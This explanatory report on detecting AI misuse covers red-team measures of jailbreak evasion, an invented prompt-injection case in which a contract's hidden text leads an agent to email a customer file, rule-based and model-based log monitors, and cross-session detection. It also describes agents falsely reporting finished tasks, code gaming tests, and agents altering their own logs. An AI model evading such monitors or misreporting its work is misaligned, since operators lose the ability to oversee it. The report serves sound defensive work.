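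After an alarm, the operator labels several hundred recent items and retrains the probes. It accepts the update if the share of violations caught and the false positive rate are each no more than five percentage points worse than before. The update met this standard in 79 of 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels. In 35 of the 79, the new probes caught no more violations than the old ones, so some of the alarms may not have needed a repair. A five-point tolerance would be far too loose for most production systems, since it is 50 times the false positive rate in the example.

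The probes can correct the guards' verdicts as well as monitor them. Across three guards and two data sets, they caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items the guards had missed. For one guard, however, the false positive rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, which would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms if violations were rare.

Like any probe, the method needs access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with most hosted filters. The changes in traffic were simulated. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several harm categories in succession, two of the five sequences ended with a new category that set off no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labels new items, so the operator would not learn whether that category had done any harm.

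## How often do determined users get past inspection?

Determined users can get past inspection, although on the best-defended systems this now takes skilled testers hours or days. Companies and government institutes measure this with red teams, testers who act as attackers and report what works. Their figures don't measure how often inspection misses violations in real traffic, and an organisation that assumes they do will underestimate how many violations are missing from its log.

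### Three measures of evasion

The attack success rate is the share of a fixed set of attacks that gets a harmful answer. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers reduced this share from 86% to 4.4%. For cyber security, OpenAI uses a similar measure, which counts refusals by the model itself rather than flags from a detector. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

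The discovery rate is the number of working attacks that testers find per thousand attempts. Effort is the number of hours it takes to find one.

Comparing a success rate with a discovery rate is misleading because they measure different things. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on its own, about 1.4% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, while testers of their final system found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.0005%. The second figure is nearly 2,800 times smaller, but it counts a much rarer event. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability only if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

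A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun, so it suits comparisons between versions of a detector. But it contains only known attacks, and real attackers try something else when one approach fails. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes did well on several fixed sets, state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They cite research arguing that achieving such a reduction is extremely challenging, if not impossible. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in a published case study that the choice of attacks can make tests of monitors misleading.

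### One discovery, many escapes

A discovery rate measures how hard an attack is to find, not how often it works afterwards. Suppose users make 198,000 failed attempts to evade a detector before one person finds an attack that works. If 50 people then use it for 40 requests each, 2,000 of 200,000 requests get through, which is 1%, or about 2,000 times the discovery rate. If 500 people use it this way, the share rises to about 9%. Reuse stops only when the operator learns of the attack and fixes the weakness, and people who use it quietly have no reason to report it.

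A plain count of known attacks is therefore a poor guide to risk. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for attacks on its cyber safeguards, based on four properties:

- how far the attack takes someone beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can obtain it

The combined score gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability gets no points for breadth, and a technique that is already public gets full points for availability.

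### The trials of Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues offered up to $35,000 to testers who could extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested four systems in separate trials. The table gives discoveries per million attempts, with exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | 95% interval |
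|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

These numbers are moderate evidence that the three newer systems as a group are harder to defeat than the oldest one, but they do not establish that any single newer system is better. If the oldest system and a newer one were equally robust, the oldest would still look this much worse by luck about 25% of the time when compared with the exchange classifier, 11% with the cascade and 15% with the final system. Together, the newer systems had 8 discoveries in 993,000 attempts, and luck would produce a gap that large in their favour about 4.5% of the time (9% counting gaps in either direction). The trials cannot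 rank the three newer systems against each other, so the paper's description of the final system as the most robust rests on very little data.

The intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat every attempt as independent, although one persistent tester can send thousands. The team also changed the conditions for the last two trials, giving testers free access and sample questions with marking schemes, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the top reward. Better-prepared testers should find more ways past inspection, but free access may also encourage careless attempts, which would lower the success rate.

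The number of attempts depends partly on the detector. The team counted only attempts by users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. The total could therefore omit a tester whom the detector rarely stopped.

Hours are no easier to compare. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system, and they report that the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to discover. The total is a better guide to how much testing a discovery takes because it includes the time of everyone who failed. But with only one discovery, the average could be anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours per discovery. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fastest discovery took longer on this system than on any other. But a system with 13 discoveries has many more chances of a fast one, and the five discoveries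 on the cascade took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the one on the final system.

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system were universal, meaning they worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one universal attack, which took 100 hours to find. Testers in the reward programme found none on the cascade, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade's published rate excludes these attacks. Nobody in the programme found a universal attack on the final system either, but a trial like this measures only what participants could do in the time they chose to spend.

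Techniques for getting past a detector can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had worked on the oldest system. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the GPQA Diamond science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. A user who evades detection may therefore get poor help, but the violation will still be missing from the log.

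### How much effort do deployed safeguards demand?

The UK AI Security Institute found universal attacks on every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Experts needed 10 minutes to extract answers about biological misuse from one system, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. A publicly known weakness was enough for the first system, while the second required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

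The same report says this progress is uneven. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and testers often found the same model's safeguards much easier to defeat in other areas. Basic, widely available attacks still defeated some recent systems. A company whose policy mainly covers fraud or confidential data should therefore not assume that its detector would take seven hours to defeat.

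More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In the institute's data, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise attributes the improvement to targeted investment by companies.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of how hard it is to get past inspection. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal attacks against the best-defended systems.

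Developers have since reported more favourable results. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that thousands of hours of pre-release testing by the US government, the UK institute and other organisations found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results from three outside testers of the model's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal attack. Four of its sessions ended with a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but Fable 5.1 had not produced all of it. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be used as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 100 queries with both harmless and harmful uses, and for none of 100 harmful ones.

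Tests of this size can easily miss rare weaknesses. If serious vulnerabilities in Fable 5.1 were as rare as in the final trial by Cunningham and colleagues, which found one in 198,000 attempts, 6,500 requests would have only about a 3% chance of finding one. Gray Swan's result of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%.

### What evasion does to the flag count

Skilled violators are underrepresented among flags because the detector misses more of their violations. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges a month, the detector catches 900 of 1,000 violations. If a group with a reusable attack adds 2,000 violations and the detector catches only 5% of them, violations triple but total flags rise by less than 1%, from 10,899 to 10,997. The group commits two-thirds of the violations but accounts for a tenth of the correct flags, so a reviewer who reads only flagged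 exchanges would conclude that most violators are unskilled.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, still using the 90% catch rate, would give about 1,100 violations instead of 3,000.

Evasion can reduce the number of flags. The table compares the original month with one in which half the violations use the new attack and one in which users commit fewer violations.

| | Original month | Half the violations use the attack | Fewer violations |
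|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 528 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 475 | 475 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| All flags | 10,899 | 10,474 | 10,474 |
| Missed violations | 100 | 525 | 53 |

The last two months have the same number of flags and the same precision, so the company could not tell them apart even if it reviewed every flag.

### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a known violation that the operator sends through its own live system, with a hidden label so that analysts can remove it from the counts. Because the operator knows how many it sent, it can measure the catch rate as the share flagged. With 200 cases a month, it could measure a catch rate of 90% to within about 4 percentage points. If the reviewers don't know which cases are planted, the operator also learns how often they dismiss a correct flag.

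The planted cases can help explain why the number of flags fell only if they include both ordinary violations and attacks that the company's own testers have found recently.

| Ordinary cases caught | Recent attacks caught | What the fall in flags may mean |
|---|---|---|
| as before | as before | fewer violations, or an attack the testers have not found |
| as before | fewer | users may be evading the detector with attacks like these |
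| fewer | fewer | the detector, its settings or the logging may have changed |

Planted cases are particularly good at exposing technical faults. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that infrastructure bugs could allow attacks even when the classifiers worked, and they recommend testing the whole system. A case planted in contractor traffic would also have revealed the Anthropic setting that turned off the biological weapons flags for that traffic.

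OpenAI does something similar before releasing a model. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company retests each known attack from earlier rounds to see whether an old weakness has returned, and runs new automated searches for other attacks to keep the collection current. The overview does not give a pass rate for either.

Planted cases can show that an attack would work, but not whether anyone is using it. To find out, the company has to look for violations among the unflagged exchanges, which evasion also makes harder. Sampling just below the detector's threshold may not help, because a successful attack may score as low as a harmless question. In the month when half the violations use the attack, reviewers sampling unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about 19,000 of them to come across one violation, and they might not recognise it.

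## How are flags combined with the logs of an agent?

An agent log records, in order, an AI agent's model calls and tool calls, with their arguments and results. An operator matches each flag to the logged step that the detector inspected, then looks at what the agent did before and after it. A document flagged for hidden instructions matters much more if the agent then sent data to a stranger than if it only wrote a summary. Matching works only if the flag and the log contain the same identifiers, and its reliability is limited by that of the log.

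### What the log holds

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which records one timed step and the ID of the step that started it. All the spans of one request form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the standard to agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that these conventions make each agent invocation, model call and tool call a span.

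For a model call's span, *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) lists fields for the provider, the operation, the model requested, the model that answered, and the numbers of input and output tokens. The overall status of the conventions is still "Development", so the field names may change.

Some vendors record flags in the same log as the agent's steps. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation for its agent software, whose built-in tracing covers model outputs, tool calls, handoffs between agents and guardrail events. If the detector comes from another company, the operator has to join its flags to the agent's log using shared identifiers.

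| Identifier | What it connects | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Session or conversation ID | all the requests in one conversation | the field gen_ai.conversation.id, if the software fills it in |
| Trace ID | all the steps in one request | the tracing software |
| Span ID | a flag and the exact step it concerns | the tracing software |
| Tool-call ID | the call the model proposed and the tool's result | the model provider or the agent software |
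| User or service identity | a session and the account behind it | the login system |
| Model file digest | a session and the scans of the file that served it | a calculation when the model loads |

A flag can be matched exactly to the agent's logs if the operator's software passes the trace ID and span ID to the detector along with the content, and the detector copies them into its flag. Matching by a model file's digest takes extra work because the model fields in the logs hold only names. An operator can add the digest to each span or keep a separate list of which file each server had loaded and when.

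### One incident in the joined record

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarise a supplier's new contract in which someone has hidden instructions. This invented record combines three sources, and every row has the same session ID.

| Time | Step | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:01 | 1 | agent log | the analyst asks for a summary of the contract |
| 10:02:04 | 2 | agent log | the agent opens the contract |
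| 10:02:05 | 2 | injection detector | flag: possible hidden instructions |
| 10:02:09 | 3 | agent log | the agent reads a customer file |
| 10:02:12 | 4 | agent log | the agent calls the mail tool with an address and an attachment |
| 10:02:13 | 4 | mail gateway | first message from the company to this address |

Each source has an innocent explanation if a reviewer reads it alone.

| Source | What it shows alone | Innocent explanation |
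|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | a contract may contain hidden instructions | the contract contains an ordinary instruction, or the agent ignored the hidden one |
| Agent log | the agent read a customer file and sent an email | the analyst asked for this earlier in the conversation |
| Mail gateway | a message went to a new address | the company has a new customer |

The joined record shows that the agent read a flagged document, then took two steps the analyst had not requested. This is good evidence of an attack, but the order of events doesn't prove that the hidden text caused the later steps. The evidence would be much stronger if the new address appeared in the flagged passage and nowhere in the analyst's messages. To check this, a reviewer needs the text of the contract as well as the flag.

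The other identifiers help narrow down the cause. The mail gateway may record only the agent's service account, so the reviewer needs the session ID to find out whose request started the chain. The model file digest lets the reviewer check whether the agent was running an approved file. If it was, a tampered model is a less likely explanation.

### Rules over the order of events

One way to detect this incident automatically is to enforce a rule that, after a detector flags a document, the agent may not write to a new address until a person approves. The rule covers several steps, so a monitor that examines each tool call separately cannot apply it.

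*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for rules of this kind, designed for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A skill's documents often contain rules, such as "check the output before you hand it over", but nothing enforces them.

VIGIL converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or failure, and part of the output. A language model then translates the written rules into formal statements, and a solver (a program that checks logical statements) determines whether the events break any of them. If they do, the solver also identifies the event responsible. VIGIL has six forms of rule, including these four:

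| Form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Absence | the agent never deletes a customer file |
| Precedence | the agent deploys software only after a successful version check |
| Response | whenever the agent edits a shared file, it later notifies the owner |
| Until | after a flag on a document, the agent sends nothing to a new address until a person approves |

A rule can also require two events to involve the same item. For example, an agent follows the rule "validate a file before using it" only if it validates the same file that it later uses.

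Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, which they labelled by hand. They compared it with two monitors that judge each action as the agent proposes it, and with Claude Opus 4.6, which read each run in full.

| Monitor | What it judges | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | the whole run, by rules | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | the whole run, by reading it | 48 | 5 |
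| Progent | each tool call, against a list of permissions | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | each action, by rules | 34 | 12 |

The gap in catch rates is too large to be due to chance. The false positive rate is less certain. The paper's abstract reports it as below 10%, but 8 of 80 is exactly 10%, and with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%.

VIGIL's advantage also depends on the type of violation. Li and colleagues selected many of these runs because a skill's documents contained an enforceable rule relevant to the run. On AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt-injection attacks in which one action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL caught 298 of 300 violating runs and raised 35 false alarms, while Claude caught 297 and raised 34. An operator that wants to detect only single forbidden actions would gain little from rules about the order of actions.

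About a third of VIGIL's catches depend on the details of each tool call. When Li and colleagues removed the step that links rules to the arguments of each call, the share of violations caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. A log that records only "the agent called the mail tool" would have the same weakness, because the rule in the example can't be checked without the address.

A false positive rate of 10% would be far too high for detecting rare attacks. If 1 run in 10,000 contained an attack, VIGIL would flag more than 1,000 harmless runs for every attack it caught. But skipped steps are much more common than attacks. In 216 test runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the team confirmed 34 of them, or 77%. In one, an agent ran deployment commands after a version check failed, although the skill's instructions said to stop. Some of the other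 confirmed alerts concern gaps or contradictions in the documents themselves rather than an agent's failure to follow them.

VIGIL's formal rules can also differ slightly between runs under the same written policy, because the language model writes them using only the actions, argument names and values that appear in each run. In one case the model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, and VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for each skill to save time. This would also make flag counts easier to compare, if the log records which version of the rules applied.

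### Where the 29.3% false alarm rate comes from

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) states that formal monitors catch most attacks but flag 29.3% of harmless runs. The figure comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), in which Kekatos and colleagues checked recorded runs against rules written in a formal language for the order and timing of events.

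The 29.3% false positive rate applies only to the generic rules in that study, not to formal monitors in general. Kekatos and colleagues call this generic layer "a triage filter, not a gate", meaning that it can help choose runs for review but should not be used to block runs. VIGIL's rate was 10% with rules taken from each skill's own documents, which suggests that specific rules raise fewer false alarms, but the evidence is weak because the two studies used different runs.

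The 29.3% also doesn't measure how much work a blocking monitor would prevent. Kekatos and colleagues never reran a task after a block, and an agent might have found a permitted way to finish it. Their data also couldn't be used to test every kind of rule. In one of their attack collections, only 6 of 483 attack chains recorded a precondition, so they could hardly use that collection to test rules about what an agent must do first.

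### Combining scores

Besides using all-or-nothing rules, an operator can add up evidence from several weak signals. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a signal appears in violating sessions than in harmless ones. If the injection detector flags a document in 90% of attacked sessions and 1% of harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 90. If the agent writes to a new address in 50% of attacked sessions and 1% of harmless ones, that signal's ratio is 50.

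Suppose also that 1 session in 10,000 is an attack, so the odds before any signal are about 1 to 10,000. If the signals are independent, the operator multiplies these odds by both ratios:

odds = (1 / 10,000) × 90 × 50 = 0.45

probability = 0.45 / (1 + 0.45) = 31%.

The probability would be 0.9% with the detector's flag alone and 0.5% with the new address alone. Joining the two records to find cases with both signals raises it to almost a third.

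The multiplication is correct only if a flagged document makes a message to a new address no more likely among harmless sessions and, separately, among attacked ones. Ordinary business letters break this condition. A harmless letter from a new supplier may ask the reader to send a signed form to a certain address. This request could trigger the detector and also lead the agent to write, legitimately, to that address.

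The table shows the effect of this on 10 million sessions, of which 1,000 are attacked. In every row, 450 attacked sessions have both signals. The rows differ only in the share of flagged harmless sessions that also have a message to a new address.

| Share of flagged harmless sessions with a new address | Ratio for the new address | Harmless sessions with both signals | Probability of an attack |
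|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 50 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 10% | 5 | 9,999 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 49,995 | 0.9% |

In the last row, the second signal adds no information to the first. An operator that assumed the signals were independent would report a probability of 31% when the true probability was below 1%.

Reviewers can detect this mistake fairly easily by taking 200 harmless sessions that the injection detector flagged and counting how many include a message to a new address. They would expect about 2 if the signals are independent, but about 20 if the true share is 10%. Checking attacked sessions in the same way is harder because there are few of them. Correlation among attacked sessions could strengthen the combined evidence, for instance if the attacks that the detector catches are also the most likely to end with an email.

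Real detectors overlap in what they catch. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it has not. A small text classifier and a language model scored the same runs, and their scores had a correlation of 0.41. Combining them raised the AUROC (the chance that a false success scores higher than a genuine one) only from 0.834 to 0.855. Anthropic's probe and classifier also made partly different errors, but nobody has shown those errors to be independent.

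### A model that reads the whole log

An operator can also give the log to a language model and ask whether the agent broke the policy. This doesn't require anyone to anticipate the order of events, and the model can take account of what the user asked for. The main difficulty is that some models miss far more violations than others.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 samples. Each example of misbehaviour has a harmless counterpart for the same task. The misbehaviour ranges from open safety violations, such as insecure code, to gaming a test without solving the problem. Miss rates ran from below 10% to about 70%.

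Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). That leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, though Yang and colleagues call the trade-off consistent. Many models were worse than another model on both measures, so an operator can often switch to one that misses less without raising more false alarms.

The wording of the request also matters. When the researchers asked the models to quote evidence for each accusation, the models missed fewer open safety violations but raised many more false alarms on harmless counterparts. Reviewers would like to have these quotations, but if an operator started asking for them, the number of flags could rise even though its agents were behaving as before.

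Training a model to detect misbehaviour helped only with the kind of misbehaviour in the training data. A small Qwen model initially missed 59% of the safety violations in code and 49% of the cases in which code gamed a test. After training on examples similar to the safety violations, it missed none of them, with a false positive rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of the test-gaming cases. After training on all the available data, it still missed 70% of the test-gaming cases.

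These samples are answers, programs and pieces of reasoning, many much shorter than an agent's log. The results are therefore good evidence that monitors vary, but they don't give error rates for logs with hundreds of tool calls. Guard models generally miss more violations when harmless text surrounds them, so long logs could well be harder to monitor.

Advani's study used 9,876 complete agent runs, which were simulated customer-service conversations in which models from eight families handled flights, shop orders and phone accounts. The benchmark compared the final state of the database with the correct one. Advani used this comparison to identify 616 runs in which the agent claimed a refund or booking that didn't exist.

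The classifier in this test used only the words and word pairs in the agent's final message. The best language model judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the conversation without that message.

| Measure | Word classifier | Best model judge |
|---|---|---|
| False successes found at a 10% flag rate | 72% | 13% |
| Precision at a 10% flag rate | 50% | 58% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Time per run | about 1 millisecond | about 4 seconds |

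The gap between 72% and 13% exaggerates the classifier's advantage, because the two methods had different test sets. The published precision and catch rates imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the base rate, and the classifier is still clearly better, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

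The classifier had also learned from labelled examples of the same kind of work. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop orders, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new area, a similar classifier reached 0.79 to 0.83. A company would therefore need to label some of its own runs first.

In a second test, a classifier that read only the sequence of calls to other software had an AUROC of 0.95, while the judges reached at most 0.54. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed the task, but the test compared false successes with runs in which the agent admitted failure. The agent had failed in both groups, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5.

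Advani attributes the judges' errors in the customer-service test to the influence of confident language. The judges rated runs with phrases such as "successfully processed" as more complete, whether or not the database had changed. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64. An agent's account of its own work is thus weak evidence in a log, and an operator that wants to know whether a refund exists should check the payment system.

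A model that reads the log also reads whatever an attacker put into it. In the incident above, the hidden instructions could include a sentence addressed to the monitor. Rules over events are less vulnerable to this because the solver compares recorded actions and values and does not follow instructions in the text.

### Missing identifiers

All three methods depend on joining flags to logs, but the most common identifiers are optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* advises software to fill in the conversation ID when it is "readily available". Otherwise, the application's developers may add it. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a request in the Drupal website software project, says that if they don't, every tool that shows a sequence of calls has to work out the grouping from undocumented prefixes, including at least one new prefix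 that no existing tool reads.

If the flag, the agent log and the mail record each lack a session ID 10% of the time, independently, only about 73% of incidents can be joined across all three. An operator might match the rest by account and time, but this could attach a flag to the wrong session if the analyst had two conversations open.

The record of a request can also be split across several agents. In the system described in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, five agents each write their own log, so following a request requires joining the logs of all the agents it reached. According to the paper, passing the trace ID from agent to agent would make it possible to follow the request directly.

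Software updates can break a join as well. Under the transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, existing tools keep using the old version of the conventions unless the operator changes a setting. Two tools may therefore use different field names for the same thing, and a search for one name would miss records that use the other.

Some gaps in the logs leave no sign. *EffGen* (2026) describes agent software whose tracing functions do nothing if OpenTelemetry is not installed. The agent works normally but produces no spans, so someone counting flags per session might mistake the gap for a day with little activity. Comparing the number of traces with the number of requests on the provider's bill would reveal the problem.

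VIGIL treats anything missing from the log as if it did not happen, so a lost record can cause a false alarm or a missed violation. For example, if the record of a version check is lost, VIGIL wrongly flags the deployment as unchecked. It also fails to detect a forbidden deletion if the record of that deletion is lost.

### Clocks and cut-off content

Separate systems have separate clocks. If the mail gateway's clock were six seconds slow in the example, the gateway would record the email at 10:02:07, two seconds before the agent read the customer file. A rule about sending data after reading the file would then not apply, and a reviewer might conclude that the email couldn't have contained the file.

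Parent IDs don't show whether the file read or the email came first, because the same agent run may have started both. A step number from the software that carries out the tool calls gives the order if the mail gateway records it. If the gateway doesn't, the operator can measure how far the systems' clocks differ and treat the order of events as unknown when their timestamps are closer together than that.

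Logs also leave out content to save space or protect secrets. VIGIL keeps only a limited part of each output, and EffGen's software removes passwords and access keys before it writes a record. These omissions can hide the link between two steps. If an agent reads a password and then emails it, and the log removes the password from both records, a reader can no longer tell that the two values were the same. An operator can keep the link by replacing each secret with a keyed digest, a short code that is always the same for the same secret but is useless without the operator's key.

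A script hides more of an agent's actions than a shortened log does. In one run that VIGIL missed, the agent started a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original, although the rules required a check in between. The log showed both actions as a single tool call. Monitoring system calls on the agent's machine would have shown the deletion.

### Logs that the agent can change

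An agent that can run commands or edit files may be able to change its own log if the log is on the same machine. Hidden instructions could then tell it to send out a customer file and delete the log entry for it. VIGIL's design avoids this problem by assuming that a trusted collector outside the agent records every tool call. An operator has to make that assumption true, for example by immediately sending each record to a server that the agent has no permission to change.

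Agents can also corrupt a record by mistake. Zheng and colleagues tested guards that compare version numbers before a database write to stop an agent from acting on outdated information. When the guard used the version number the agent wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the number the surrounding software recorded as the agent read the data. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown. Agents can make the same error with session IDs and step numbers, so the surrounding software should supply those too.

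*NovaFabric* (2026) proposes tamper-evident logs for agent runs, which make later changes detectable. A common method stores in each record a digest of the previous record. If someone changes an old record, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the next. The operator also has to keep the latest digest somewhere else, because an intruder could otherwise delete the last few records or recalculate the whole chain unnoticed. The method cannot detect a record that was false when the agent wrote it, so the software that carries out a tool call, rather than the agent, should record the call.

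## How is misuse found across sessions and accounts, and who keeps the data?

To find misuse spread over many requests, an AI provider must keep those requests for a time and analyse them together. In 2026 this led to a dispute between Anthropic and its business customers over who should hold the stored text and who may read it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered systems that leave the text under the customer's control, but outsiders still can't tell how well either system detects misuse.

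### Why checks on single exchanges miss a divided task

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might routinely ask either question. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time will score both as harmless, and a threshold low enough to flag them would also flag administrators.

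Stolen access keys cause the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that a thief's requests look ordinary individually, and only a change in the account's behaviour over time reveals the theft. Agents can also divide the work themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

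An invented example shows how much linking can help. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business accounts and, in a given month, 2% ask about software weaknesses, 2% about remote access and 2% about what security tools detect. Flagging each topic separately would produce 6,000 flags. If the three interests were unrelated, only about one harmless account would ask about all three, so an attacker who did would stand out.

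In practice the interests are related, because security staff ask about all three topics. If security staff are half of the people who ask about each topic, about 1,000 harmless accounts match the pattern. Linking then reduces 6,000 flags to about 1,000 accounts, but it can't separate the attacker from the security teams. Telling them apart requires knowing whose account it is, and the customer is usually the one who knows.

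The provider can't tell in advance which requests it will need, because the first one looks harmless until the others arrive. Keeping only the flags would not help, since no single request raised one. The provider can also miss the pattern by deleting requests too soon. If someone sends one relevant request every ten days, a seven-day store never holds more than one, while a 30-day store holds three.

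### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, meaning the provider discards prompts and outputs after processing them. Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

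By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Some of the first objections came from customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. InfoQ (2026) described teams that had chosen Bedrock to keep their data inside Amazon's cloud and now had to turn on a data-sharing setting. Three days after the models became available there, Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw them, citing a US export-control directive. The models later returned, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now provides for Amazon to store the text and have its own staff review flagged traffic.

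Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out more general objections from regulated companies. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its clients, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Anthropic lists storage as a separate problem from who does the reviewing, so letting customers review their own flags would not have been enough. Help Net Security, however, concludes that customers objected only to who did the reviewing.

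OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that its own rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* on 19 August 2026 and promised to keep offering zero retention. Customers store the text on infrastructure they control, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

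When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text, and uses these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can show OpenAI the relevant text to appeal. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so it can review them manually, because US law requires it to report such material.

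OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but the paper does not appear to have been public by late November. Without it, outsiders can't check how the software reads a customer's text while keeping that text from OpenAI's staff.

Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses some possible methods in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator can't read, and remote attestation proves to an outsider which software is running there. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether Private Safety Processing uses either method.

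### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. Customers can separately choose to store the text in their own cloud accounts, to hold the encryption keys, and to have no Anthropic employee review anything, so arrangements may differ between customers.

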